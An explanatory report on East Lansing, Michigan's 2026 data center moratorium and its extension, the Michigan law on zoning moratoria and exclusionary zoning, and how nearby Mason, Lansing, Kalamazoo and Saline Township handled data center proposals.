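# East Lansing's data center moratorium and the zoning rules meant to replace it

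## What did East Lansing decide in August 2026, and why?

In August 2026 the city council of East Lansing, Michigan, extended its moratorium on data centers by six months, to March 17, 2027. A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications for a given land use. This one began on March 17, 2026, and was due to end on September 17. The city has no zoning rules for data centers, so its planners are using the time to write them.

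East Lansing borders Lansing, the state capital, and is home to Michigan State University (MSU). Its council has five members, including the mayor. The city has hardly any industry. Its two industrial districts contain eight parcels totaling 15 to 20 acres, and MSU owns two of them. Nobody had formally applied to build a data center in the city when the council first voted for the pause, and nobody had by late October.

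City staff asked for more time so they could meet with experts before making recommendations, according to *East Lansing Plans 'Data Week' Ahead of Proposed Data Center Regulations*, published on October 1 by the local news site East Lansing Info. Mayor Erik Altmann made a more political argument. He said the city would avoid the backlash in some nearby communities by proposing stricter zoning requirements from the start, Roth reported in *East Lansing extends data center moratorium as it plans zoning changes* (2026) for the public broadcaster WKAR. The case for a six-month extension rests on what the staff still had to learn, since the city could adopt strict rules sooner by copying another city's ordinance.

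Altmann's prediction is also open to some doubt. In nearby Mason, residents fought a new data center ordinance because they feared it would encourage development, and the council repealed it in March, according to WKAR's *East Lansing passes data center moratorium while evaluating zoning ordinances* (2026). Any ordinance short of a ban sets out how a developer can get a data center approved, and people who object to that will probably object to a strict version too, though it may look less like an invitation than a loose one.

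### What the pause covers

A data center is a building that houses computers that store, process and send digital data. On May 13, Landon Bartley, East Lansing's principal planner, described three main types to the city's Planning Commission. In an enterprise center, a company runs its own computers in a building it owns. In a colocation center, companies lease room in a shared building. Hyperscale centers are the largest, and a developer usually builds each one for a single big cloud or AI company. East Lansing Info reported in *East Lansing Weighs Data Center Rules Ahead of Moratorium Deadline* that residents worried mainly about hyperscale centers. But the moratorium applies to any data center proposal, including a small one.

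A zoning ordinance is the local law that divides a city into districts and regulates what owners may build in each and how projects are approved. Staff can approve some projects "by right", meaning without a hearing, because those projects meet the written rules. Others need a special use permit, which the city grants case by case after a public hearing, subject to listed standards and conditions.

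East Lansing's zoning ordinance does not address data centers. The Manufacturing district allows light industrial uses such as food production and motor vehicle repair. The Office Industrial Park district allows research laboratories, mass timber production and recreation facilities, but not most manufacturing, assembling or processing. A planner reviewing an application would have to decide whether a data center is more like a laboratory, a light factory or nothing on either list, and that decision could determine whether neighbors got a hearing.

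A moratorium delays that choice. It does not halt projects that already have approval, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* on a similar pause in North Carolina. Lyon Township, Michigan, adopted a 180-day pause in May 2026, too late to affect Project Flex, an already approved hyperscale campus of 1.8 million square feet, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers the clock is ticking* (2026). East Lansing had no pending projects when it acted, so none gained approval before its pause.

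### The vote of March 17

The council unanimously adopted the original six-month moratorium while two nearby cities, Mason and Lansing, were facing public outcry over data center proposals. According to the agenda item, the zoning code did not adequately account for how data centers might affect the environment, public health and safety, the look and character of the community, and other land uses. Bartley told the council that the pause would give planners time to learn about data centers and write an ordinance to regulate them.

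The city attorney, Steven Joppich, raised a narrower problem. In East Lansing Info's *East Lansing Council Delays Vote on Apartment, Places Moratorium on Data Centers*, Joppich is quoted as saying that the ordinance "has some areas of uncertainty" about how the city would process an application if one arrived. That is a gap in procedure, and a short amendment could close it, for instance by saying that every data center needs a special use permit. The agenda item described a gap in substance. To close that one, the city has to decide how much noise is too much at a property line and how much water a cooling system may use, and few city planning offices have that knowledge in-house. Much of the year-long pause comes down to this second job. (Michigan law also limits how far a city can go toward banning a land use outright, so waiting indefinitely was not an obvious alternative.)

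Councilmember Kerry Ebersole Singh voted for the pause but worried about forgoing opportunities while the city was starting its budget season with a significant deficit. Singh argued that data centers could diversify the tax base, and said some developers also offer "pretty significant community benefit packages", meaning money or amenities for the host town.

The council addressed this concern without adopting a shorter moratorium. Staff agreed to notify council members of any informal inquiries from possible developers, and the council could then discuss lifting or shortening the moratorium. This was a modest safeguard because no level of developer interest would require the council to act. In August, the council extended the moratorium.

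Some people outside the council chamber were less open to a deal than Singh. In FOX 47 News' *East Lansing Reviews Data Center Zoning Laws* (2026), a reporter asked Danita Brandt, a resident at a council meeting that spring, about a "perfect data center" with no effect on the environment. Brandt called the idea "some sort of oxymoron" but still wanted the city to hold public meetings and present all the facts and numbers before deciding, which is close to what the planners later attempted.

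### The workgroup and its missed date

The Planning Commission had until September 17, the day the first pause ran out, to finish a study and send the council its recommendations, FOX 47 News reported. The detailed work went to an internal workgroup with representatives from the Planning Department, the Department of Public Works, the Commission on the Environment and the Planning Commission. The city was still forming this group in mid-May, two months into the six-month pause. The group was due to begin a few weeks later and meet every two weeks, and Bartley hoped to put recommendations before the council on July 21.

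That schedule was tight from the start. A group that began in early June would have met three or four times before July 21. The council would then have had about eight weeks to turn recommendations into law before the pause expired. East Lansing must hold public hearings at both the Planning Commission and the council before it adopts a zoning ordinance. In August the staff were asking for time to meet experts before making recommendations, so the July date had evidently passed without any.

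If the pause had lapsed in September, applications would again have been allowed with no clear way to handle them, the situation Joppich described in March. Lansing had also passed its own six-month moratorium in July, after the company Deep Green withdrew its plan for a downtown data center there in April, as Michigan Public reported in *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). That would have left East Lansing more exposed than before, because a developer who couldn't build in Lansing that autumn could have applied there instead.

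Extending a moratorium can look like stalling, and officials elsewhere in Michigan think a city can answer that suspicion by showing evidence of its work. Dan Swallow, the city manager of Saline, said his city could in theory extend its one-year moratorium, but "you have to show that you've made progress" toward adopting rules, according to The Sun Times News (2026). His remark was about Saline and is not a court ruling, but East Lansing did have progress to show.

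Its earliest product was a document that planning staff prepared for the Planning Commission's May meeting. The document listed the main concerns about data centers: heavy use of electricity and water, air pollution, noise and risks to natural features. It also described what draws developers to Michigan (abundant water, existing infrastructure and a state tax break) and what some towns hope to gain, such as new jobs, tax revenue and a use for neglected sites. It suggested studying several policies, including addressing quality-of-life effects in the industrial zoning rules, requiring property tax guarantees from developers, and linking data centers with other industrial infrastructure.

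The planners had looked at where a data center could go in the city, and Bartley said that evening that "right now, there's essentially nowhere." East Lansing Info's October story attributes a similar finding to a preliminary staff report in August, but it links to the site's own story about the May meeting, so the August date may be a mistake.

The pause offered some protection even though a planner read the city's code as leaving essentially nowhere to build. The city's own attorney found the code unclear, and a developer with a good lawyer might have read it differently. The city also has eight industrial parcels, though they are small. Still, the shortage of land made a large project unlikely in the short run. The city was therefore in less danger than the alarm in neighboring towns might suggest, and it was probably giving up less of the revenue that Singh had in mind.

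### The final report and the outside experts

After months of meetings, the workgroup produced a final report that explains what data centers are, how they affect the environment and how other municipalities regulate them. The report makes six policy proposals. One is to examine whether the existing industrial districts are the right place for data centers. Another is to require a special use permit and a public hearing for each project, which would settle the procedural question from March. The group also wants to mandate green building practices such as closed-loop cooling, which removes heat by recirculating liquid in a sealed system.

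By October 1 the staff had draft ordinance language and had discussed it with two MSU professors, Erik Nordman (Agricultural, Food, and Resource Economics) and Jean Hardy (Media and Information). Bartley said their feedback was generally positive, though they pointed out some inconsistencies. They suggested that the rules distinguish between data centers of different scales, and advised the staff on the requirements, such as clean energy sourcing, that a project must meet to qualify for Michigan's sales and use tax incentives.

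The advice on scale addresses a real weakness of the pause, which treats a small server building and a hyperscale campus alike. The draft rules that the workgroup previewed three weeks later sorted data centers into micro, standard and hyperscale. The general approval deserves less weight, because it reached the public through the planner in charge of the project and neither professor's department is an obvious source of expertise in acoustics or cooling equipment, where the draft would have to set technical limits. The staff seem to have known this, since they were still looking for more experts to provide technical analysis. Seven weeks after the news of the extension, the work that justified it was still in progress.

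The city also planned a "Data Week" of public events around the city and the university for October 19 to 23, including a presentation on environmental impacts to the Commission on the Environment. On October 22, the workgroup previewed its proposed rules at a community meeting. Bartley had hoped on October 1 to introduce an ordinance at the council's November 17 meeting. By the time of the preview, that was the earliest possible date, and Bartley expected the process to run into late December or early 2027.

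The city received "quite a few inquiries" from developers both before and during the moratorium, Bartley said in East Lansing Info's *New Data Center Regulations Previewed at Community Meeting*. An inquiry carries no commitment, and no developer had filed a formal application. The lack of applications is hard to interpret, because developers have little reason to prepare one that the city won't consider during the moratorium. Bartley said "I think there's interest here", but that none of it was yet "real, formal interest".

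## Can a Michigan city pause data centers, and could it ban them?

A Michigan city can probably pause data centers for up to a year if it adopts the pause in the right form and uses the time to write rules. It probably can't ban them. Neither answer is certain, because no Michigan statute expressly authorizes a zoning moratorium, and the state's rule against bans has an exception for places with no suitable land, which East Lansing might try to invoke.

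### Where the power to pause comes from

Michigan cities can zone only because a 2006 state law, the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act, lets them. The act also sets the steps a city must follow, but it has no provision for moratoria. *A zoning moratorium should only be done with caution*, a guide for local officials from Michigan State University's outreach arm, MSU Extension, points out that this leaves no set procedure for adopting one, so a city has to guess which steps a court would later expect.

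A city's authority to impose a moratorium could come from two sources. One is section 201 of the act, which lets local governments regulate land development to promote public health, safety and welfare. The power to write rules arguably includes the power to pause applications while writing them. The other is the police power, a local government's general authority to protect the public. MSU Extension's *Caution* describes the authority in section 201 as only "inferred" and suggests that a city amend its zoning ordinance to provide for moratoria.

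Courts have been fairly tolerant of short pauses. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe argued that a 32-month freeze on building had taken their property and that the federal Constitution entitled them to compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a temporary freeze isn't automatically a taking, though it conceded that a pause of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. In *Bronco's Entertainment v. Van Buren Township* (2005), the federal appeals court that covers Michigan upheld a 182-day moratorium as "of a reasonably short duration". Michigan's own appeals court let stand a pause on building permits in one Grand Rapids district in 1973 and a brief halt to sewer connections in Harrison Township in 1977, but in 1983 it said that courts do not look on moratoria with favor.

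MSU Extension concludes from cases like these that a city must act in good faith and keep the pause reasonably short. It also says the text of a moratorium should have a narrow subject, start and end dates, a description of the direct and immediate threat to public health, safety and welfare, and findings of fact that support that description.

East Lansing's moratorium meets most of these criteria. It has fixed dates and applies only to data centers, although it is broad for a data center moratorium because it covers facilities of every size. The city's good faith is easy to defend. No developer had an application pending, so the council wasn't singling anyone out, and the workgroup went on to produce a report and draft rules.

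The findings are weaker because the March agenda item listed community character and aesthetics beside public health and safety, and a building's appearance is hardly an immediate threat. A city with no applicants and very little industrial land would also struggle to show that any danger was imminent. A judge might overlook these weaknesses if the pause was short and hurt no identifiable person, but a developer with land under contract would challenge them forcefully.

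### The wind farm case

The form of a moratorium can matter as much as its content. A resolution is a formal decision that a council can usually make in one vote at one meeting. An ordinance is a local law, and a council must give notice and hold a public hearing before changing its zoning ordinance. Ellington Township, in Michigan's Thumb region, used a resolution to stop a wind farm and lost in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan (*Tuscola Wind III, LLC v. Ellington Township et al*, 2018).

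Tuscola Wind III, a company owned by NextEra Energy Resources, proposed 55 turbines in Tuscola County, 19 of them in Ellington Township. The township had prepared for this in January 2015 by replacing its half-page wind ordinance with a much stricter one that limited noise and shadow flicker and set minimum distances for the turbines. A wind project also needed a special land use permit, also called a special use permit.

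Opponents wanted even tighter rules. In April 2016 the township board paused wind applications for 120 days while its Planning Commission considered amendments. The commission recommended none. After the pause ended, the company applied and paid $65,000 into an account for the township's consultants. The commission set a hearing for December 5.

The November election then put four new members on the five-member board. According to the company, all four belonged to a local group that opposed the project. Two days after they took office, the board held a special meeting and hired an attorney who had already drafted a renewable 12-month moratorium. The board passed the moratorium by resolution, four to one, under the police power, and the application did not advance.

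The township argued that its moratorium wasn't zoning because it only stopped permits temporarily and left the zoning ordinance, which governed land use, unchanged. On that view, the township didn't have to follow the Zoning Enabling Act, whose procedures it admitted it had skipped. The argument has some merit.

Judge Thomas Ludington found the argument "counterintuitive". Before the resolution, companies could apply to build wind projects and the board had to consider their applications. The resolution ended both. While the moratorium lasted, nobody could use any land in the township for a wind project, and deciding how people may use land is zoning. The township also relied on a 1990 law dictionary to distinguish a "moratorium" from a "suspension", but the judge found that the definitions in the 2014 edition overlapped.

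The judge could also rely on *Krajenke Buick Sales v. Kopkowski* (1948), in which the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a "temporary measure" on building permits because the city had not followed the zoning statute. Under that ruling, a temporary zoning rule needs the same procedure as a permanent one.

The ruling also had a second, independent ground. Under the doctrine of legislative equivalency, a council can repeal or suspend a law only by an act of equal rank. A resolution ranks below an ordinance, so the township couldn't use one to suspend its wind rules, whatever its police power allowed. The court declared the moratorium void, so the township could no longer use it to avoid considering the application. But the ordinance set no deadline for a decision, and the judge left the timing open.

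### The state cases that accepted resolutions

State judges have been more lenient. In *Dan & Jan Clark v. Orion Township* (2009), the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld a moratorium on development and rezoning applications that the township had passed by resolution, first for 120 days and then for another 180. The judges noted that the pause lasted less than a year and only delayed new petitions until the township had reviewed its master plan, the document that sets its long-range goals for land. They also gave weight to the fact that applicants could request a waiver and get a hearing on it. The appeals court was similarly lenient in the 1973 Grand Rapids case, where it said that a halt on permits involving demolition, which the city had written into its building code, was not zoning.

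Both sides can cite the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Rollingwood Homeowners v. City of Flint* (1971). It describes resolutions as suited to "short-term purposes", which helps a city defending a six-month pause, but it also calls an attempt to legislate by resolution "simply a nullity".

Ludington didn't follow *Clark* because the opinion is unpublished, so it doesn't bind other courts, and because it never directly addressed the older decisions holding that a resolution can't suspend an ordinance. The facts also differed, since Ellington's two moratoria would together have blocked wind applications for most of two years, and the second offered no waiver.

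Those are good reasons, particularly the one about the older decisions. But a federal trial judge who applies state law is predicting how the Michigan Supreme Court would rule, and Michigan's courts are free to disagree. A city that pauses by resolution for less than a year therefore has a real defense, though a weaker one than an ordinance would give it.

### How other Michigan cities chose

Kalamazoo used both forms in turn. On August 17, 2026, its city commission unanimously passed a one-year resolution that stopped applications for data centers, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining, according to Watershed Voice's *Kalamazoo City Commission passes one-year data center moratorium* (2026). Public comment lasted almost three hours. Much of the debate concerned Harbor Farmz, a cannabis company that was marketing its building as a possible data center, though nobody had filed an application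 for the site.

The city then went through the longer procedure. Its planning commission held a public hearing in early September (Dunmire, 2026, *Kalamazoo works to add data center moratorium to zoning code*). Later that month, Assistant City Planner Bobby Durkee explained that the first action had been just a resolution, and that putting the pause into the zoning code would make it "enforceable under our zoning and development code, and the state's enabling act" (McNeill, 2026, *Kalamazoo city commission approves data center moratorium*). The city commission held its own hearing on October 5 and gave final approval.

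This is a sensible way to stop applications quickly and put the pause on a sound legal footing, and it closely follows the logic of the Ellington ruling. But it also makes the pause longer. The new version runs to October 5, 2027, according to McNeill's *Kalamazoo city commission enacts one-year moratorium for data centers* (2026). If Kalamazoo uses the full term, it will have refused applications for more than 13 months, counting from the August resolution.

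Ypsilanti's council passed a 60-day emergency ordinance and a 365-day resolution on the same night in March. WEMU's *City of Ypsilanti passes data center moratorium* (2026) explained that an ordinance puts the city in a stronger position than a resolution if a developer sues. After the first 60 days, the pause depends on the resolution alone unless the council replaces the ordinance.

Lansing acted by ordinance, according to a legal notice from the City of Lansing (2026). Oshtemo Township, next to Kalamazoo, is also using ordinances to extend its pause through 2027. Its board approved the first reading on November 24 and set the second for December 8, as reported in Public Media Network's *Oshtemo Township Moves to Extend Data Center and Energy Storage Moratoriums* (2026).

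Many places have passed only a resolution. The City of Saline passed one lasting a year, The Saline Post reported. Flint's council did the same in June by a vote of 7 to 1, according to Terry (2026) in *After community members speak out, council votes to temporarily halt data centers*.

### Resolution or ordinance in East Lansing?

It is unclear which legal form East Lansing's moratorium took. East Lansing Info and WKAR reported the unanimous March 17 vote, but neither named the instrument. FOX 47 News described a Lansing councilmember's draft resolution as "similar" to East Lansing's measure, which is weak evidence that East Lansing also used a resolution.

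The timing of East Lansing's pause fits a resolution, or perhaps an emergency ordinance like Ypsilanti's, but not a full zoning amendment. The pause took effect on the day of the vote, and neither outlet reported a Planning Commission hearing beforehand, which the city needs before it changes its zoning ordinance.

If the council used a resolution, the Ellington ruling is the main legal threat to the moratorium, and *Clark* is the city's best defense. East Lansing's position is slightly weaker than Orion Township's was. The *Clark* judges stressed that Orion's whole pause lasted less than a year, while East Lansing's lasts exactly a year with the extension. Orion also let applicants ask for a waiver. In East Lansing, council members may discuss lifting the pause if staff tell them about an inquiry, but that arrangement gives developers no right to a hearing.

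Unlike Ellington, East Lansing could argue that its pause suspends nothing, because its zoning code doesn't address data centers. Ellington's ordinance expressly provided for wind projects, and its moratorium took that away. Ludington distinguished the Grand Rapids case because that city had regulated something its zoning code didn't address. The argument would help East Lansing with legislative equivalency, but it would help less with the first ground of the ruling, because a one-year ban on building data centers is still a rule about the use of land.

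An ordinance that the council passed in one evening would have the same legal rank as the zoning ordinance, but the council would have skipped the hearing that the Enabling Act requires.

A judge may never decide whether East Lansing's pause is legal, because it lasts only 12 months and a lawsuit could take longer. Ellington's board passed its moratorium in November 2016, the company sued the following March, and the ruling came in March 2018, almost 16 months after the vote. A developer who won would also gain little, because the city would only have to consider its application under the existing code, which on Bartley's reading has almost no room for a data center.

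Developers do sue when they have more at stake. Petrus (2026) reported in *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project* that Raeden Acquisitions and Cal Realty filed a federal lawsuit in August against Gibraltar, a city south of Detroit, claiming that its moratorium unlawfully stopped their application. They had proposed a 100-megawatt data center on the site of the former McLouth Steel plant, according to Allnutt (2026) in *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*. Gibraltar's moratorium is to last a year, the same total as East Lansing's, but like Ellington's, it affected a project that was already awaiting approval.

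East Lansing could remove the doubt by holding the hearings, as Kalamazoo did. But the pause is due to end in March, so the city would do better to hold hearings on the permanent rules instead.

### Six months, then six more

MSU Extension suggests that a city limit a moratorium to six months or less, possibly with one extension of up to six months "based on newly stated facts". East Lansing has used the full year, with a first term of 184 days and an extension of 181. Michigan Public reported that Lansing's pause runs from July 27, 2026, to January 25, 2027. That is 182 days, the same length that the court upheld in *Bronco's*.

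The condition about new facts is harder for East Lansing to meet than the one about length. In August the staff wanted more time to consult experts, but that shows only how far their work had progressed, not anything new about data centers or the danger they pose. The city had stronger new facts available: Lansing's July moratorium and the inquiries from developers. Putting those on the record would have comfortably satisfied the guidance.

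None of this guidance is law, and *Tahoe-Sierra* shows that a much longer moratorium can survive a constitutional challenge. But MSU Extension warns that courts will probably be skeptical of a moratorium that lasts more than a year. A second extension would push East Lansing's moratorium past a year, weaken the defense based on *Clark*, and invite the complaint that the city is using repeated pauses to impose a ban.

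### What the law says about bans

Section 207 of the Zoning Enabling Act restricts what Michigan lawyers call exclusionary zoning. In many places the phrase refers to rules that keep poorer or minority families out of wealthy areas, and laws against that practice date from the early 1900s, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. In Michigan it also covers zoning that shuts out a type of land use. MSU Extension's *Restrictions on Zoning Authority* (2002, revised March 2026) quotes the section's one-sentence test in full.

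Section 207 applies to "a zoning ordinance or zoning decision", so a developer can challenge a single refusal as well as the written rules. Neither may "have the effect of totally prohibiting" a land use within the city. Because the test is effect, a city can break the rule without adopting a ban, for instance by permitting data centers only on a type of land it doesn't have. But the section bars only total prohibition, which leaves room for restrictions such as limiting data centers to a few sites and requiring a special use permit for each.

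A ban is unlawful only where there is a "demonstrated need" for the use, either in the city or in the surrounding area. East Lansing therefore can't justify a ban just by showing that its own residents don't need a data center. Even where that need exists, a city may ban a use if the use is unlawful, which data centers are not, or if the city has no location "where the use may be appropriately located".

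Public officials and reporters often leave out the conditions. When a Kalamazoo commissioner suggested banning data centers in August, City Attorney Aaron Leal advised that an outright ban would violate the Zoning Enabling Act (McNeill, 2026, *Kalamazoo city commission sends data center moratorium to planning commission*). Briscoe (2026), in *State and local communities wrangle over data centers*, also reported that section 207 prevents outright local bans and that communities are turning to strict limits instead.

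This is sound practical advice, because a city that bans data centers risks its own legal fees on an argument about need or location. But it slightly overstates the law, since either argument could succeed somewhere.

"Need" is the harder of the two to define. The "quite a few inquiries" from developers that Bartley described show that companies would like to build in East Lansing, but not that the Lansing region lacks data centers. It isn't clear what would count as a regional shortage, since a data center in Ohio can serve customers in East Lansing, while a gravel pit or landfill there could not serve them as well. A city could argue that no particular place needs to host a data center, and a developer could answer that none would get built if every place reasoned that way. The best-known Michigan data center case might have settled the question, but it ended before a court ruled on it.

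### The Saline Township lawsuit

Saline Township, in Washtenaw County, has 2,277 people and is separate from the City of Saline. The developer Related Digital asked the township to rezone 575 acres from agricultural to industrial research use for a large data center. Residents worried about noise, their wells and electricity shortages, and the board rejected the request 4 to 1, according to The Saline Post's *Related Digital, Landowners Sue Saline Township for Rezoning Denial*.

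On September 12, 2025, the landowners and a company affiliated with the developer sued in the county circuit court. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that their complaint alleged exclusionary zoning, which they said occurs when "a community unreasonably excludes a legitimate land use", in breach of the Michigan Constitution. They also alleged a due process violation and asked for an injunction that would let the project proceed.

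Part of the complaint concerned the township's zoning map. The township allowed this kind of building in an industrial district called I-1, but no land in the township was in that district. The developer's attorneys called the I-1 district "mere window dressing", Inside Climate News reported. This is the plainest form of the argument from "effect", that allowing a use only in a district with no land amounts to banning it.

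The township's lawyers took the claim seriously. David Landry told residents that the plaintiffs had offered evidence that a data center was a legal use for which there was a demonstrated need. Landry added that it would be reasonable to assume the surrounding area meant all of Washtenaw County, according to The Sun Times News. The other lawyer, Fred Lucas, passed on a warning that the plaintiffs might add a claim for money damages. Lucas said a northern Michigan township had recently been ordered to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute and called such an outcome "rare, but it's not impossible", Planet Detroit (2025) reported.

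The board settled after more than two hours in closed session, with every member but Supervisor Jim Marion voting for a consent agreement, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. The final consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order, reached the court on October 15, barely a month after the lawsuit began.

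The deal let the data center go ahead in return for $8 million for fire services in the area, $4 million for a farmland preservation fund and $2 million for community investment, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. The $14 million total is about 0.2% of the $7 billion cost of what became a data center for Oracle and OpenAI.

A nearby landowner, Kathryn Haushalter, later tried to intervene. She alleged that the board had not voted on the settlement in public, and her attorney argued that the deal was a kind of conditional zoning that the township's ordinance forbids. A county judge denied the motion, according to Planet Detroit, but Haushalter and other residents had also filed a separate complaint.

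No judge decided whether Saline Township had broken the rule against exclusionary zoning, so the case is poor evidence of what the law requires. It does show how the law can pressure a small government, because the township abandoned a decision it had made by a 4-to-1 vote before a court had ruled on the claim. A larger city with more money and a better record might hold out longer, but the possible damages would grow with the size of the project it had refused.

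### Could East Lansing say it has no room?

East Lansing seems at first to fit the exception about location. A lawyer for the city could cite in court Bartley's remark at the Planning Commission's May meeting that there was "essentially nowhere" to build.

Bartley's statement would probably hurt the city as much as it helped, because it described what the present zoning rules allow. The exception depends on whether the city contains a suitable place for data centers, and a city can't create the exception by zoning no land for them. If it could, Saline Township's empty industrial district would have been a defense, but it was the core of the complaint. Bartley seemed aware of the difference. East Lansing Info reported that at the same meeting Bartley also asked which land the city would want to rezone if it decided that data centers belonged in an industrial district, which is close to what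 a judge would ask.

The defense is also weaker for small data centers. A city of apartments, houses and a university can make a good case that it has no appropriate place for a hyperscale campus, but that case is much harder to make for a building under 10,000 square feet, the workgroup's proposed limit for a micro data center. The exception would therefore support a ban on all data centers only if even the smallest had no appropriate location in the city.

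A shortage of empty land doesn't settle the question either. Kalamazoo lacks large undeveloped spaces, as Leal pointed out in October, but Harbor Farmz's facility director thought the company's site there, which already had a building on it, would be "a prime location" for a data center. Leal, who had already advised against a ban, gave the lack of space as a reason for the city to write its own rules instead of borrowing another community's.

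The workgroup's draft would not ban data centers in East Lansing. It would allow them in the two industrial districts, where there is some land for them, which puts the city in a better position than Saline Township. How much better depends on how usable the parcels are. If a court treated all data centers as one land use, a single workable site for a small one might be enough to defeat a claim of total prohibition. If it treated hyperscale centers as a separate use, the city would have to rely on arguments about need and location.

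A noise or water limit that no real data center could meet would also effectively ban data centers, even if the zoning map allowed them. According to MSU Extension, due process requires a zoning rule to serve a legitimate public purpose, relate directly to it and impose no more regulation than that purpose needs. The city's rules can lawfully be "stricter from the start", as the mayor has promised, if the city can explain each number. That gives the staff a practical reason to keep looking for engineers, since a planner who borrowed a decibel limit from another town might have trouble defending it under questioning.

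The council will also have to be careful after the rules pass, because section 207 applies to individual decisions and Bartley expects that any larger data center would need a rezoning. The council can reject a rezoning for good site-specific reasons, such as traffic or nearby homes. If it rejected every request and nobody could build on the eight parcels, a developer could make much the same argument that Related Digital made in Saline Township.

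## What did East Lansing learn from Mason and Lansing?

Roth reported in August that Mayor Altmann plans to avoid a backlash by proposing stricter rules from the start. Events in Mason and Lansing only partly support that plan. Mason's council also wrote its rules before any developer applied, and its mayor also thought they were strict. The council repealed them six weeks later under pressure from residents, many of whom objected that a data center wouldn't need a special use permit. In Lansing, the fight was over one small building, whose developer had already promised much of what a strict ordinance would require.

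### Mason writes its rules early

Mason, a small city south of Lansing, was drafting a data center ordinance in November 2025 although nobody had proposed a data center there. Mayor Russell Whipple said developers with plans for huge tracts of land had caught nearby townships "flat-footed" because the townships' ordinances gave them little leverage, according to WKAR's *Mason prepares for data centers before they come calling*. Four months later, East Lansing's planners gave much the same reason for the city's moratorium.

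The draft set standards for noise, building height and water use, and the city scheduled two open houses where residents could ask about it. At a hearing in December, the Planning Commission voted the draft down, to applause, and then approved an amended version after many of the opponents had gone home, some thinking the plan was dead. WKAR's *Residents fume as Mason pushes ahead with data center regulations* reported that Christine Baxter, who stayed to the end, said "it seems almost cheated". Some of the amendments were meant to make the draft tougher, including requirements that a data center produce 10 percent renewable energy on site and use natural gas instead of diesel for backup power.

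On January 5, Mason's city council voted 4 to 2 to advance the ordinance. It would create a zoning district, "Technology Innovation (M-3)", for data centers and other large technology facilities, with rules on setbacks, noise and vibration, lighting, emergency generators, hazardous materials and closure. The council paired it with a moratorium that would end in mid-March or when the ordinance passed, according to WKAR's *Mason City Council could adopt new data center zoning rules Monday* (2026). The city then invited written comments and received 114.

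About half of the people who commented lived in Mason. Whipple said in an interview for WKAR's *Mason mayor blames outsiders to city for pushback on data center regulations* (2026) that the most hostile opponents were "very predominantly non-residents" who had spread misinformation. The count gives that complaint some support, but it also means that dozens of residents in a small city wrote comments.

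The council adopted the ordinance 5 to 2 on February 2, after an hour and 45 minutes of nearly all hostile public comment.

### "The welcome mat"

Mason's city staff argued that rejecting the ordinance for a new district would not keep data centers out, because a developer could still apply under the looser rules of the existing industrial district, M-2, which treated a data center like any conventional industrial use. WKAR's *Mason passes new rules for data centers over public outcry* (2026) reports that staff also told the council that state law prevented a ban, and that some of the public's suggestions, such as very large setbacks from homes and schools, would rule out every site in the city and amount to exclusionary zoning.

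Whipple added that setting rules for a type of development is not the same as approving one, and that the ordinance contained many requirements no other development in Mason had to meet. He also openly wanted growth. He said the tax base had not grown substantially in many years and that, without new revenue, the city was getting closer to a tax increase.

Megan Short, a Mason area resident, told the council that the ordinance would be "the welcome mat" for data centers. M-3 would allow data centers by right, but Short wanted each one to need a special use permit. At a later meeting, Short called by-right approval the ordinance's "most critical flaw" because it "removes meaningful discretion over whether a project is appropriately sited", according to WKAR's *Effort to hold referendum on Mason data center ordinance* (2026).

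Staff and residents were partly arguing about different things. Staff compared the M-3 standards with those in M-2 and found the new ones tougher, which they probably were. Short cared about who would make the decision and whether neighbors would have a say. Strict standards can still leave residents with no chance to object to a particular site, and Mason's council seems to have underestimated how much that mattered.

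The council tightened the text on the night it passed. It limited average noise at a residential boundary to 55 decibels over any 24-hour period, barred water rates below what households pay, and required developers to submit estimates of their water use and proof of enough electrical capacity. Councilmember Jerry Schaffer spent nearly an hour proposing more than two dozen further amendments, but only one passed, a change to the berm requirements.

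Another resident, Patrick Lind, objected to Whipple's remark that the city couldn't prohibit data centers any more than it could prohibit an ice cream shop. Lind thought a 300-acre scrap yard would be a fairer comparison. That better describes the neighbors' experience, but the legal problem remains because the rule against exclusionary zoning can protect scrap yards too.

### The petition and the repeal

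Opponents petitioned for a referendum on the ordinance. Baldori Law, which represented the petitioners, reports in *Mason Repeals Its M-3 Data Center Ordinance* (2026) that they submitted 755 valid signatures when they needed 600, and that the council's formal receipt of the petition on March 2 suspended the ordinance. The council then had to repeal the ordinance or let voters decide in November. Councilmember John Vercher, who had helped write the ordinance, said he was disappointed but thought the council should repeal it because "the people have spoken".

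The Mason City Council repealed its data center ordinance on March 16, by 4 votes to 2. Whipple voted for repeal because suspending the ordinance would have kept the council from replacing it until the election, while repeal allowed the council to pass a different one at its next meeting. Schaffer, who had voted against the ordinance in February, also voted against repealing it and asked why the council couldn't work with residents to "strengthen this weak ordinance". Although he voted for repeal, Whipple was unhappy with the result and said, "We're in chaos," according to FOX 47 News' *Mason City Council Votes to Repeal Data Center Ordinance* (2026).

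Before the vote, City Manager Deborah Stuart said the city had confirmed, at a company's request, that its existing code classed a data center as a warehouse. The city was also evaluating a request for utility service. With the new ordinance suspended, Stuart said, "we have to follow what's on the books", as quoted in FOX 47 News' *Mason residents gather signatures to suspend M3 zoning ordinance, forcing council decision*. Mason's moratorium was due to end by mid-March, so the repeal probably left the city without a moratorium or special rules for data centers.

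Baldori Law describes the outcome more favorably, saying that a developer must now work within Mason's existing zoning or change it through a process that residents can see. That is true, but on land where Mason already allows warehouses, a developer might not need a zoning change. Stuart's account suggests that the staff had been right about the fallback, and that residents had replaced an ordinance they disliked with one that protected them less. Residents may still have preferred this outcome if they expected the council to propose a better ordinance later.

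East Lansing's council voted for its own moratorium the next evening.

### Mason since March

Mason's council has not yet produced anything better. By June, a developer wanted to build a hyperscale data center on nearly 400 acres of farmland in Vevay Township, just outside the city, using Mason's water and sewer systems. Stuart told the council that the project would bring at least $500 million in taxable investment and more than double the city's tax base.

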